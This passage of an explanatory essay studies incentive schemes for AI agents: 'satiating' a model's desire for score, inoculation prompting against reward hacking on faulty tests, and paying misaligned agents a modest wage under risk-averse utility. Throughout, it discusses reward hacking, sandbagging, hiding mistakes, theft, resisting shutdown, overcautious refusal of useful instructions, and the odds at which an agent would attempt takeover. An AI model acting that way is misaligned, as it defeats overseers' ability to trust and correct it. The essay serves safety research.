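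Developers would also have fewer natural examples of misconduct to study if the model were satiated. On the other hand, a model is easy for others to recruit if it has an unmet want that would take little to satisfy. Mallen points out that a rival or another AI could offer it the same score.

### Creating a want that developers can satisfy

Much existing reward hacking may be a habit rather than a way to get a higher score. A model that has learned to end a test program before the tests run may keep doing it even when it can't raise its score. Only one of the two reward-hacking models that Højmark and colleagues tested had become much more responsive to the grader.

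Redwood Research therefore proposes deliberately giving models a desire to score well on the current task before reinforcement learning begins. It calls this desire a spillway motivation, after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. The model would also want to do what its developers intend. If a faulty test made an honest solution fail, the model would cheat to score well, and training would strengthen that limited desire instead of, say, a general inclination to deceive. When the model later did real work, the developers would tell it that its score was already at the maximum, leaving its desire to do what they intend to guide it.

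The "score" here is the one an output deserves, just as a piece of schoolwork deserves the same grade even if the teacher writes down the wrong one. Altering a stored record would therefore gain the model nothing, and developers can satisfy its desire for a high score by declaring that every output now earns full marks. The proposal also requires a model that never wants more than the maximum, cares only about the current task, believes its developers and ignores scores offered by anyone else.

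If the model can lose the guarantee for bad behaviour, it has a reason to make all its work look good, even when it isn't, but an unconditional guarantee doesn't deter bad behaviour. The prompt Redwood drafted promises a high score as long as the model faithfully attempts its tasks, but also shows it a scoring function that always returns the maximum.

The desire for score might also replace the good motive during training, since a model can earn a high score without the good motive if it wants the score enough. If the model learned its skills in order to score well, it might not use them once it is guaranteed a full score. If the method did turn scattered habits into a single goal, the model might become better at planning how to achieve that goal.

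### Giving permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting addresses the same training problem without promising the model anything. Anthropic describes it as changing the training prompts to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour, then using the model with normal prompts. A developer who expects a coding model to exploit faulty tests would tell it during training to pass the tests by any means. The developer hopes the model learns to cheat only when asked.

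In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt says that the model always speaks Spanish, the model later answers in English but keeps the capitals. Because the prompt already called for Spanish, training did less to make it a general habit.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models trained with this kind of prompt still learned to cheat on coding tasks but showed much less of the wider misconduct that otherwise followed. However, Redwood's researchers point out that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic probably trained with inoculation prompts, still cheats on impossible tasks and sometimes on possible ones. They suggest that because the prompt always recommends cheating, a model that ignores it and cheats every time can do as well in training as one that follows it.

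A spillway motivation is supposed to be present before reinforcement learning starts, so it doesn't depend on the model attending to an instruction in every attempt. Developers could use both the motivation and the instruction, but the two might interfere with each other, because training could strengthen the desire for score instead of the willingness to follow instructions.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another alternative, in which each training prompt carries a label for the type of evaluation. Developers could later use the label to name a better evaluator than was practical in training, such as a person who spends 100,000 hours checking one answer. This relies heavily on the model's ability to generalise, whereas telling the model that it has full marks is a simpler message.

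### Testing a "satiated" model

In May 2026, the group behind the spillway proposal published a first test, *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and 103 difficult programming problems. In each problem, they changed one test so that it expected an answer that was off by one. A correct program would therefore fail and earn no reward. The prompt listed all the tests, so the model could earn full reward by writing the expected answers directly into its code. The experiment went as follows:

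1. The researchers trained the model on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company. PRISM-4 has a mild desire for a score of 1, and the company satisfies it by guaranteeing that score. These documents came to 5.2 million tokens, mixed with 14.4 million tokens of ordinary web text and a small amount of material describing two ways to cheat.
2. In a supervised "warm-start", they trained it to imitate worked examples on 200 easier problems with faulty tests. In each example, an "unsatiated" PRISM-4 reasons that only cheating will earn the score, and cheats.
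3. They trained it with GRPO on 93 of the difficult problems, telling it each time that it was PRISM-4 and unsatiated.
4. They tested it on the other 10 problems, telling it that it was satiated.

For comparison, they trained other copies with inoculation prompts. The general prompts encouraged cheating, for example by explaining that it would help developers find weaknesses in their tests. A specific prompt told the model to write the expected answers into its code.

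| Method | Cheating at test |
|---|---|
| Spillway training with the warm-start | about 10% |
| Spillway training without the warm-start | about 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | about 50% |
| Inoculation prompt naming the hack | about 0% |

The first result looks promising because the same model had learned to cheat nearly every time when unsatiated. But the test had only 10 problems, so a 10% rate could mean that the model cheated constantly on one problem or occasionally on many. With one general inoculation prompt, cheating at test fell to zero in one of two runs, and the researchers could not identify why. If the 50% in the table comes from that prompt, it averages two very different outcomes.

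The comparison is also unequal, as the paper acknowledges. The spillway model received two kinds of preparation before reinforcement learning, and the inoculated models received none. The warm-start also showed the model the hack it would later use. A developer who knew the hack beforehand could use the specific inoculation prompt, which did better, or detect the cheating and penalise it. The 50% result is therefore a generous comparison for the spillway method, and the 0% result is a fairer one.

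The warm-start may also have left reinforcement learning with less to change. After it, the model already cheated in about 40% of attempts when unsatiated and almost never when satiated. Reinforcement learning then only had to raise the unsatiated rate to nearly 100%, which might have disturbed the satiated rate less than starting from zero would have. The specific inoculation prompt had a similar advantage, because it produced a lot of cheating from the start. This can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers picked out 6 of their 95 runs in which the amount of cheating learned in training did not predict cheating at test.

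### A satisfied desire or a learned cue

Commenters on the results suggested a simpler explanation. The model might have learned to cheat when the prompt contains the word "unsatiated" and not to cheat when it contains "satiated", without pursuing a score at all. They asked for a control in which the training and test prompts contain two unrelated phrases. Another useful control would be to give the same worked examples to a model that had never been given any text about PRISM-4.

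Two details support the commenters. First, the warm-start contained no examples of a satiated PRISM-4, but the example that the researchers publish includes a statement by PRISM-4 that it would write the correct program if it were satiated. The model had therefore been trained on text describing how a satiated PRISM-4 would behave. Second, the unsatiated model also cheated on simple tasks with correct tests, where honest work would have earned full marks. A model motivated both to help and to score well would have no reason to cheat there, and the researchers agree that this model had not absorbed the intended motives.

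The model trained without the warm-start still cheated, even though the label changed in the same way between training and test. Reinforcement learning alone therefore did not turn the label into a cue, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation. The warm-start could still have made the label a cue.

Other experiments show how easily models link behaviour to features of a prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated in nearly all attempts when the training prompt mentioned a loophole, and hardly ever when the researchers removed the mention at test time. The gap is about as large as in the spillway experiment, even though nobody had taught these models to want a score.

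Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tried training prompts unrelated to the behaviour, such as a fact about Venus. In several of their seven setups, an irrelevant prompt also made the trained behaviour less common once the prompt was removed, but in one setup it made the behaviour more common. When they replaced a single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed phrase, the bad behaviour often returned. Most of their results come from a single run per condition, and the models learned by imitating examples rather than by reinforcement learning.

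The effect of inoculation seems to depend partly on what the prompt means. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation prompts cut wider misconduct in three small models from about 7% to 0.3% or less, a larger reduction than placebo prompts produced. A spillway model might likewise respond to both the meaning and the wording of its guarantee.

If wording matters, a slightly different prompt could bring the cheating back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model never gave a harmful answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were harmful when it was asked how to make one in the maritime industry. The researchers found the same pattern after inoculation. Prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could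 trigger misconduct even when their meaning was the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when models trained on their own outputs, as they do in reinforcement learning. A prompt that says "satiated" may look very similar to one that says "unsatiated", so the spillway researchers would need to test for this risk directly.

One such test would describe the guarantee in new words, without "satiated" or "PRISM-4". Another would promise a fixed score of 0.5 whatever the model did. This would not satisfy a desire for a score of 1, but the model would gain nothing by cheating, so a model that reasoned about its score should behave honestly. A model that had only learned to respond to the word "satiated" would have no reason to behave honestly.

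### What the documents can change

A later experiment raises doubts about the documents used in the first step. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used the same Llama model and similar coding problems with incorrect tests. To test whether documents could have the same effect as an inoculation prompt, they trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults and as compatible with good behaviour. These documents totalled about 200 million tokens, nearly 40 times as many as the PRISM-4 documents.

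The model seemed convinced by the documents, as it defended reward hacking in interviews and debates and approved more of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it behaved worse in other situations than a model trained without the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. An inoculation prompt kept misconduct close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their own open models, so its success may depend on the setup.

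Documents that created a new association could still change what the model learned. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents in which reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it used that kind of moral reasoning more often. Jose and Stastny suspect that the first set of documents failed because the model already associated cheating with bad character, and the documents may even have strengthened that association.

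They did not test a guaranteed score, so their result doesn't contradict the 10% figure. But it weakens one of the main reasons for preferring a spillway motivation to an inoculation prompt, which was that early training could replace the link between cheating and worse misconduct. It also means developers can't confirm the new motive just by asking the model about it. The documents also made the model learn to cheat sooner, a drawback foreseen in the spillway proposal.

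The spillway experiment also hasn't settled the dispute about effort, because its reported results count only cheating. A satiated model that stops cheating might write a careful solution or a lazy one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* shows why the difference matters. Inoculation was meant to stop models agreeing with users' false claims, but the trained models rarely went on to give the right answer. In the spillway experiment, every training problem had a faulty test, so the training had nothing useful to teach. The researchers note that not training the model at all would have worked best in their setup.

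## Could a modest wage keep a misaligned agent cooperating?

A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might want something other than a score, and a guaranteed score would then not satisfy it. Money and computing power would help it reach almost any goal, so developers could pay it a wage in these resources for as long as it cooperates.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discussed incentive methods, which try to make cooperation the best way for an AI system to reach its own goals. He also discussed goals that modest resources can satisfy, which make these methods cheaper. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, works out how small the wage could be. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, credits Carl Shulman with a detailed treatment in 2010 and lists a dozen proposals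 since 2023 for paying AI systems or making deals with them.

Thornley and MacAskill want developers to make AI systems risk-averse in resources. Such a system values each further unit of money or compute less than the one before, so it prefers a modest sure sum to a gamble on a large one. For example, it would take $40 over a 50% chance of $100. Developers would still try to give the system good goals, and its risk aversion would matter most if they failed.

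### The price of cooperation

Suppose a misaligned agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and every extra dollar buys the same number of them. The agent is then risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. Suppose it also thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it control of everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Rebellion is then worth half of everything on average, so the developers would have to offer more than half even if the agent fully trusted them to pay. If it thinks they are only 51% likely to pay, the offer has to exceed 0.50/0.51, or 98%, of everything. Nobody would want to pay this much, the agent could use the money to seize the rest, and it probably wouldn't believe the promise.

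Forethought recommends aiming for a different utility function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α measures how risk-averse it is. Economists call this form of utility function constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. With α = 0.01, $100 gives the agent a utility of 0.63 and $400 gives it 0.98, and no amount of wealth can give it more than 1.

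With the same odds as before and an offer of x dollars, rebellion is worth 0.50 × 1 = 0.50, and cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperation is worth more than rebellion when e^(−0.01x) is below 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.20. Forethought gives the figure as about $394.

This sum is the present value of all the agent's future pay. If the agent discounts future money at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is enough. For an agent that writes 100 tokens a second, that comes to about 1.2 cents per million tokens, roughly 0.1% of what the leading developers charge for their best models. Forethought suggests paying tens or even thousands of times more, partly to allow for errors and partly because AI systems may deserve fair pay.

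If P is the agent's estimate of the chance that it gets paid for cooperating, and R is its estimate of the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the required offer is

x > (1/α) × ln(P / (P − R))

The table applies this to several pairs of estimates, rounding the dollar amounts up.

| Rebellion succeeds | Payment arrives | Risk-neutral agent needs | Agent with α = 0.01 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 20% of everything | $22 |
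| 50% | 90% | 56% of everything | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% of everything | $394 |
| 50% | 50.1% | 99.8% of everything | $622 |
| 95% | 90% | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

The offer stays small even when the agent thinks payment is only slightly more likely than a successful rebellion. If the agent thinks payment is no more likely, no amount of money will persuade it to cooperate.

The result also depends on the utility function having an upper limit. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth would also take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100. But if it had a 50% chance of seizing everything and a 51% chance of being paid for cooperating, it would need a payment of 96% of everything to cooperate. Cautious choices about small sums are therefore weak evidence that an agent would cooperate for a modest payment when the stakes are enormous.

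Another reason Forethought gives for choosing CARA is that an agent's existing wealth doesn't affect its choices between gambles. A person with a million dollars may happily bet $100, but a CARA agent with a million dollars is as cautious about that bet as one with nothing.

### When a small theft is enough

A larger α makes an agent more risk-averse, which can make rebellion less attractive, but if α is too large, the agent may be satisfied by so little that it prefers to steal a small amount. In Forethought's example, an agent can either cooperate for a 51% chance of receiving $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success.

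| α | Value of cooperating | Value of stealing $10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) = 0.50 | 0.99 × (1 − e^(−0.1)) = 0.09 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 0.51 × (1 − e^(−394)) = 0.51 | 0.99 × (1 − e^(−10)) = 0.99 | Steal |

With α = 1, the first $10 gives the agent almost all the utility it could get, so it cares only about which option is more likely to work. The agent switches from cooperating to stealing at an α of about 0.07. Raising the wage doesn't help with the more risk-averse agent, because a payment it has a 0.51 chance of receiving can never have an expected utility above 0.51.

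The less risk-averse agent has the same weakness, but it takes a larger theft to tempt it. With α = 0.01, it prefers a 99% chance of stealing $73 to a 51% chance of any wage, however large. Lowering α to 0.000001 raises that threshold to about $724,000, but also raises the wage needed to prevent rebellion to about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks this could still be affordable for a very capable system.

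Changing α therefore moves both figures together, and only more trust improves the ratio between them. If the agent with α = 0.01 were 99.9% sure of being paid, it would prefer a wage worth $472 to a 99% chance of stealing any amount. So an offer that the agent barely believes might prevent a rebellion but still leave the agent willing to steal.

### Ordinary rule-breaking

In that example, an employee who steals gives up the wage, but in practice an employee who steals usually keeps drawing a salary until somebody notices. Forethought's basic deal works the same way, since the agent gets its wage as long as it follows instructions and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious. Overseers would notice a rebellion, at least if it failed, but they may not notice everyday misconduct. The wage discourages such misconduct only through the chance of detection, as in the deterrent-wage formula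 from contract theory.

Suppose an agent with α = 0.01 fully trusts its developers to pay it $394. If it steals money, it keeps both the money and its wage unless it is caught, in which case it loses both. Staying honest gives it a utility of 0.98, on a scale that can't exceed 1. The expected utility of theft therefore can't exceed the chance of escaping detection, so a chance of detection above about 2% is enough to deter it, however much there is to steal. With a wage worth $800, a chance of about 0.03% is enough.

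These figures are very low, but they rise quickly when the agent doubts it will be paid. If it sees only a 51% chance of receiving the $394, the overseer needs an 8.7% chance of detection to deter a theft of $10, and a 39% chance to deter a theft of $100. No wage deters the agent if it is certain that nobody will notice the theft.

Much of the overstepping by current coding agents earns them no money. Suppose the server agent likes finishing its jobs, and using an administrator's password to finish one adds 0.05 to its utility. Losing the wage would lower its utility by at most 1, so the overseer needs at least a 5% chance of detection, whatever the wage. With a risk-neutral agent, a bigger wage could make up for weaker detection. The upper limit on utility lets a modest wage prevent rebellion, but it also limits how strongly money can discourage anything else.

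Smaller penalties for smaller offences don't work well either. If an agent with $800 loses half of it, its utility falls only from 0.9997 to 0.98. The overseer has to take nearly all the money to lower the agent's utility substantially, and the agent then has little left to lose by rebelling.

Like a cap, a wage also does nothing about an agent that misunderstands its limits.

### Money or points

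Points would be cheaper than money and easier to control, and guaranteeing a model enough score to satisfy it is already a way of paying it in points. Forethought prefers real resources because a system that is easily satisfied with points may still have an ambitious goal of another kind, such as making paperclips without limit, as in Mallen's extreme case.

Resources are different because an agent can turn them into whatever it wants. If the agent that wants as many paperclips as possible knows how many a dollar buys and acts on that knowledge, it has to be risk-neutral about dollars. Training that makes it risk-averse about dollars must therefore change what it wants, give it false beliefs about what money can do, or make it act irrationally. Forethought conjectures that the training would mostly change what the agent wants, since false beliefs and irrationality would hurt its performance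 on other tasks.

The conjecture seems plausible for an agent that behaves consistently across situations. But a model could also learn a narrow habit of picking the safe option when a question looks like a lottery. This habit would be irrational for a paperclip maximiser, but it would barely hurt the model's performance on other tasks, so training would put little pressure on the model to lose it. Or the model might recognise that it is being trained and fake the caution it is supposed to learn.

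The agent must also regard what the wage buys as secure. Thornley argues that an agent that wants to create paperclips can "bank" its wage by making some. The wage only needs to secure part of what the agent wants in this way. An agent whose goals depended entirely on events in the distant future might see cooperation itself as a gamble. Forethought calculates that this uncertainty matters very little. In an example where a successful rebellion would produce 1,000 paperclips, allowing for any amount of it raises the required payment from 392.95 paperclips to 393.18.

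### Whether a satisfied agent works hard

An extra $10 adds 0.095 to the utility of an agent with nothing, but only about 0.00003 to that of an agent with $800. Forethought argues that the richer agent won't necessarily stop trying, because these numbers describe only which gambles an agent prefers, not how hard it will work for the next $10. People work less for a dollar when they are rich because they dislike effort, and developers might be able to train AI systems that don't mind it.

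The reply is mathematically correct, since an agent with no other use for its time would work just as hard for a gain of 0.00003. But the gain is so small that the slightest dislike of effort or interest in something else would outweigh it. So the claim that risk aversion won't reduce effort depends on whether training can make the model almost completely indifferent to effort, which is an empirical question.

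Even if the richer agent doesn't mind effort, its caution could cause trouble. It would refuse a difficult assignment with a $10 bonus if it saw more than about a 0.003% chance of losing the $800 as a result. It would also have a strong reason to hide an honest mistake if it thought the overseer might treat the mistake as misconduct.

Forethought points out that most hedge fund traders are cautious with their own money, and their employers design bonuses to encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money. Developers could do the same for an AI system. They could also pay it to stop sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can). Suppose a task would reduce the agent's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral agent would want nearly 2% of everything to do it, while an agent with α = 0.01 would want $1.99. Both figures assume the agent keeps the payment even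 if it later rebels and fails, so the payment secures its work on this task but not its loyalty afterward.

Paying for work that nobody can yet judge is harder. Forethought suggests paying later. If the agent expects to wait five years, the $394 becomes about $633. The agent must also think it is more likely to be paid for good work than either to succeed in a rebellion or to be paid for bad work that looks good. A reader asked whether developers should pay an agent for reporting that it knows of no adequate plan for aligning a superintelligence. Thornley would treat this report like a proposed plan, which presumably means paying the agent if the report later proves right.

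### Believing the offer

Everything so far depends on the agent's estimate of P, the chance that it will be paid. As with a guaranteed score, the agent has reason to doubt the people who control what it sees, and users also make offers they don't intend to keep. A payment due in ten years might depend on institutions that no longer exist by then.

Forethought describes several ways to make offers to AI systems more believable. Employees could make personal promises, and companies could adopt honesty policies or give a team the job of paying AI systems. A charitable trust could have a legal duty to meet AI systems' reasonable requests. The most ambitious option is to give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. Like Mallen, Forethought considers it most important that developers keep their promises, both during and after training. Small payments are easier to promise credibly,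 since developers would gain almost nothing by withholding them.

Realistic safety tests need not undermine this trust. A fake opportunity to escape lowers the agent's estimate of R, because any real opportunity might be another test. A fake offer of payment lowers P. Developers who also made fake offers would lose much of what they gained from the fake escape opportunities.

An outsider might also try to hire the agent. If the agent thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 and the outsider is at most 50% likely to pay, it will prefer the developers' offer however much the outsider promises. Forethought concludes that risk-averse agents care more about how credible an offer is than how big it is, and that developers will usually be more credible than outsiders.

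But by the same arithmetic, a more credible outsider could outbid the developers. If an outsider put $100 in the agent's account in advance, with a 99% chance that the transfer was genuine, the offer would be worth 0.63 to the agent, compared with 0.50 for the developers' offer. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Mallen suggested that adversaries have the advantage. Thornley answered that any message from an outsider could be a test by the developers, and that developers can also watch the agent more closely and build up a record of paying. His answer seems a good reason to expect developers to win most of the time, provided they have earned the agent's trust.

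### Agents that can afford to wait

Like a guaranteed score, a wage can't restrain an agent that becomes powerful enough. Thornley calculates that an agent with α = 0.01 that is sure of a wage worth $800 attempts a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 99.97%. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the developers will stop paying, the threshold falls to about 90%.

Forethought accepts this limit and hopes to use the period before such agents exist, when developers could pay weaker ones to reveal their goals, find security flaws, monitor other systems and help align their successors. Mallen calls the approach a potentially good backup if misalignment seems very likely, the agents have less than about an 80% chance of taking over, and developers can't pause. He would not make it the main plan, and Thornley agrees that it should be a failsafe.

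Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a different objection in the same discussion. A risk-neutral agent might attempt a takeover that was very likely to fail, and the failure would be strong evidence of the danger. A risk-averse agent might do nothing, or accept its wage, until it was strong enough to win. Thornley replied that waiting for failed attempts means accepting a real chance that one succeeds. He also suggested that anyone with access to a misaligned agent could see the problem for themselves by giving it money to donate to a particular charity, promising that it will face no consequences, and checking whether it spends the money on something else. MacAskill made a similar point to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, arguing that evidence an agent reveals for payment could serve as a warning without the damage.

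Greenblatt still thinks people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than evidence from a deal. On balance he would prefer risk-averse agents to risk-neutral ones, though without much confidence. He also worries that companies would refuse to use a model that openly accepted such deals and would keep retraining until they had one that didn't, which might select for models with more dangerous motives.

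Extreme caution can make an agent disobedient. The CARA function falls steeply below zero, so with α = 0.01 a loss of 2,000 has a utility of about −485 million. Forethought describes an agent that would give up a near-certainty of unlimited paperclips to avoid one chance in 100 million of such a loss. An agent this averse to losses in human welfare might refuse a useful instruction, or do something drastic, to avoid a tiny risk of disaster. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with welfare maximisation and prefers goals such as following instructions within fixed limits.

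### Teaching risk aversion

Developers could describe the desired caution in the documents they use to shape a model's character, or train the model on cautious answers to hypothetical questions. Forethought also proposes two methods that use real money. In Resource Lottery Training, the model chooses between options such as a certain $4 and a 50% chance of $10. Training rewards the choice that fits the desired α, and the model then spends what it wins, subject to safety checks.

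The other method, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, leaves the tasks and their rewards unchanged but also pays the model according to the reward it earns. In a task with a single step and no earlier pay, the payment for reward r is

payment = −(1/α) × ln(1 − βr)

where β is a small number that sets the scale. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, a reward of 5 brings $69 and a reward of 9 brings $230. Now suppose a model can get 5 for certain or take an even chance of 9 or 0. The gamble pays more on average, $115 instead of $69, but its average reward is only 4.5. A model that chases the highest average pay therefore scores worse, and training corrects it.

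This method puts pressure on a model that already pursues money, but it doesn't create that interest. A model that ignored the payments and aimed for the highest reward would score just as well as one with exactly the right utility function. The method also can't teach risk attitudes from a plain pass-or-fail score, because agents then prefer the higher chance of passing whatever their attitude to risk. Forethought notes that most pass-or-fail training already includes other adjustments, such as length penalties, and that developers could let the model bet on its own success.

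The main reason for optimism is that risk aversion is easier to reward correctly than most goals. Checking which of two lotteries has the higher expected utility takes a line of arithmetic, whereas judging whether a million lines of code follow an instruction is hard. Training also doesn't have to produce an exact α, since a wide range of values would make cooperation affordable. However, nobody can train a model on a real opportunity to take over the world, so the caution it learns with small sums has to carry over to that case.

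### What language models choose

Current models show some risk aversion. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest made them more cautious in economic decisions. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its risk appetite by 2% to 8%.

These attitudes may not be stable, though. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models. Those trained to reason made much the same choices regardless of the order of the options or whether they were framed as gains or losses. Conversational models changed their choices with the order and the framing, which would make them unreliable partners in a deal.

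*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can move a model towards a chosen utility function, including CARA. Whether the caution survives when the stakes rise is more important. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. The table shows how often the model chose the safer option, which represents cooperating with people, at astronomical stakes.

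| Training on low stakes | Safer option chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |
| Comparing better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | 39% |

The caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude. But even in the best result, the model chose cautiously only about 70% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues say is not consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

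In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, including Thornley, tried describing risk aversion as part of the model's character. They wrote short first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the CARA formula. They then trained a copy of the model that couldn't see the statements, using a copy that could as its teacher. The training used 960 open-ended situations and left out the test's two-option format.

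Both Gemma models learned to choose almost as cautiously as their teachers, while two Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions. When the researchers changed the format, for instance by hiding the decision inside a larger task, the best Qwen students averaged 90% and 95%, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the test format itself. For the Gemma models, training on the test format worked as well or better. Statements about what the model is like worked better than rules about what to do, and adding worked examples usually worsened the results.

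A model could answer some of the questions correctly without having learned anything like the CARA function. In one, an agent with $70,000 can take an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and it loses everything if the gamble fails. With α = 0.01, losing $70,000 is so bad that the model only has to pick the option less likely to ruin the agent. Other questions do test for too much caution. On gambles close to the point where the target agent would be indifferent, the largest Gemma model was too cautious every time, an error that makes small thefts more attractive.

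The prizes in these tests are imaginary, so the results don't show that a model would give up a real opportunity for a real wage. As a side effect, all four models also became more inclined to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, which could raise the wage required. The figure of 10 cents a day assumes an agent that discounts the future at 10% a year. For an agent that discounted it at 10% a day, the same $394 would require a wage of about $39 a day.

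## Where does the comparison with a paid employee fail?

Most arguments for fixed pay, including the one for a wage of 10 cents a day, treat an AI agent as a kind of employee. Employment models usually describe a worker who wanted things before taking the job, dislikes effort beyond some point, could work elsewhere, fears dismissal, and is the same person from one payday to the next. The employer can make promises but can't decide what the worker believes. A learned agent may differ on all of these points, though not all the differences count against caps and fixed payments.

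### Pay persuades, but training creates

An employer who moves a window installer from a piece rate to an hourly wage changes what the installer gains by working faster, but the installer still wants money and everything else they wanted before. In training, however, the reward helps to produce the aims that the agent will later act on. For example, a linear clean-up reward may give an agent a liking for deleting files that it didn't have before.

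This is the largest difference from employment, and it makes the timing of a cap important. A cap that applies from the start of training removes some of the pressure on the agent to develop a taste for excess, which no bonus cap can do for a person. If developers train an agent on a linear reward and announce a cap only later, the linear reward has already shaped the agent. The announcement won't change the behaviour of an agent that deletes files out of habit. A flat reward doesn't help during training either, because an agent learns nothing from it.

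*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) notes that people arrive at work with their own goals, so employers have to give them reasons to put the employer's interests first. A designer sets an AI system's goal, so in principle the two have the same goal and no incentive is necessary. But the written reward may differ from what the designer wants, and once training has started, the system and its designer can end up working against each other. This account assumes that the agent adopts the written reward as its goal, which training doesn't guarantee.

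The comparison works better for users than for developers. Phelps and Ranson point out in *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023) that a user normally gets a model that somebody else has already trained, using the judgements of a particular group of people. For the user, the model's aims exist before the job begins, and retraining it is often impractical. They therefore suggest trying outside incentives, as employers do.

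### Effort and alternatives

A salesperson who has reached a bonus cap has a reason to stop working, because more work takes effort and earns nothing extra. Suppose the server agent finds the effort of deleting each gigabyte as bad as losing 0.01 points. Under the capped reward, freeing 100 GB is then worth 99 points and freeing 400 GB is worth 96, so the agent stops at 100 GB. If it doesn't mind the effort, both are worth 100 points and it has no reason to stop. A cap is therefore weaker for an agent that doesn't get tired, but a fixed wage is stronger, because the main drawback of flat pay for human workers was that they did somewhat less work.

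Developers can create a cost of effort by charging an agent for the tokens it uses. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models effort as a token budget and also lets the agent choose which language model does the work. In one experiment on maths problems, the principal tried 21 shares of the payoff on an agent that had already learned to respond to such contracts. After 3,000 episodes, the principal settled close to the share that theory predicts. Standard contract theory can therefore describe a software agent reasonably well, at least when researchers have trained the agent to pursue the payoffs in the model.

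In the clean-up, however, a token charge discourages the agent from checking who owns a file once it has its 100 points, because each check uses tokens and earns nothing. If tokens were free, the agent would not have to choose between deleting and checking, and the multitask argument for fixed pay would be much weaker.

Employees can also leave for another job, which raises the wage needed to prevent shirking. In the earlier example, that wage was 70 a month. It would fall to 61.50 if dismissed workers could never find another job, and to 11.50 if unemployment was also worth nothing to them. A model can't resign and apply elsewhere, so a fixed payment too small to keep a person from shirking may be enough for a model.

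This advantage disappears if the agent can copy itself to another computer or seize what it wants, because it can then weigh the payment against those alternatives. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) doubt that AI systems would gain much from repeated cooperation with people if even the police and the military couldn't constrain them, because such systems could make copies of themselves to do the work or force people to do it.

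### Dismissal, memory and belief

For a model, dismissal might mean that the overseer ends the session, retrains the model or stops using it. If the agent doesn't mind any of these, the misconduct clause in a fixed payment has no effect unless the agent values the payment itself. If it minds very much, the clause discourages misconduct that the overseer would detect, but also gives the agent a reason to hide mistakes and resist shutdown.

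Retraining has no real counterpart in employment. It can make misconduct rarer even if the agent never feared being retrained, so a penalty in training doesn't depend on the agent caring about its job. However, an employer who dismisses a dishonest worker hires someone else, while an overseer who ends a session and restarts the same model gets the same dispositions back.

A wage spread over many tasks also deters misconduct only if the agent expects to be there to receive it. Suppose misconduct is worth 30 to the agent and the overseer has a 0.2 chance of detecting it, so the agent must have at least 150 at stake to be deterred. It earns 10 per task and loses all future pay if caught. If it believes it has a 95% chance of continuing after each task, its future pay is worth 190 and it behaves. If it believes the chance is only 50%, its future pay is worth 10, which is too little to deter it.

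Unlike an employee, many models start each conversation with no memory of the last one, and thousands of copies may run at once. Carlier and Davidson note that a system that is switched off after use can't easily carry its earnings forward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* treats this as something designers can change. An agent that keeps its memory, position and reputation for weeks has more reason to value the future, and the contract can let it keep them only if it behaves well. But memory would also let an agent with a daily cap hold work back for the next day. A reward cap in training doesn't require the model to remember payment, because the training update changes the model directly.

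An employer can lie to a worker about a bonus but can't rewrite the worker's memories. Developers can train an agent to believe that its fixed payment is certain. This makes the payment a stronger incentive if the agent can't tell that the belief was trained in, but a weaker one if the agent knows developers can do this, because it then has less reason to trust any promise they make.

### The terms nobody writes down

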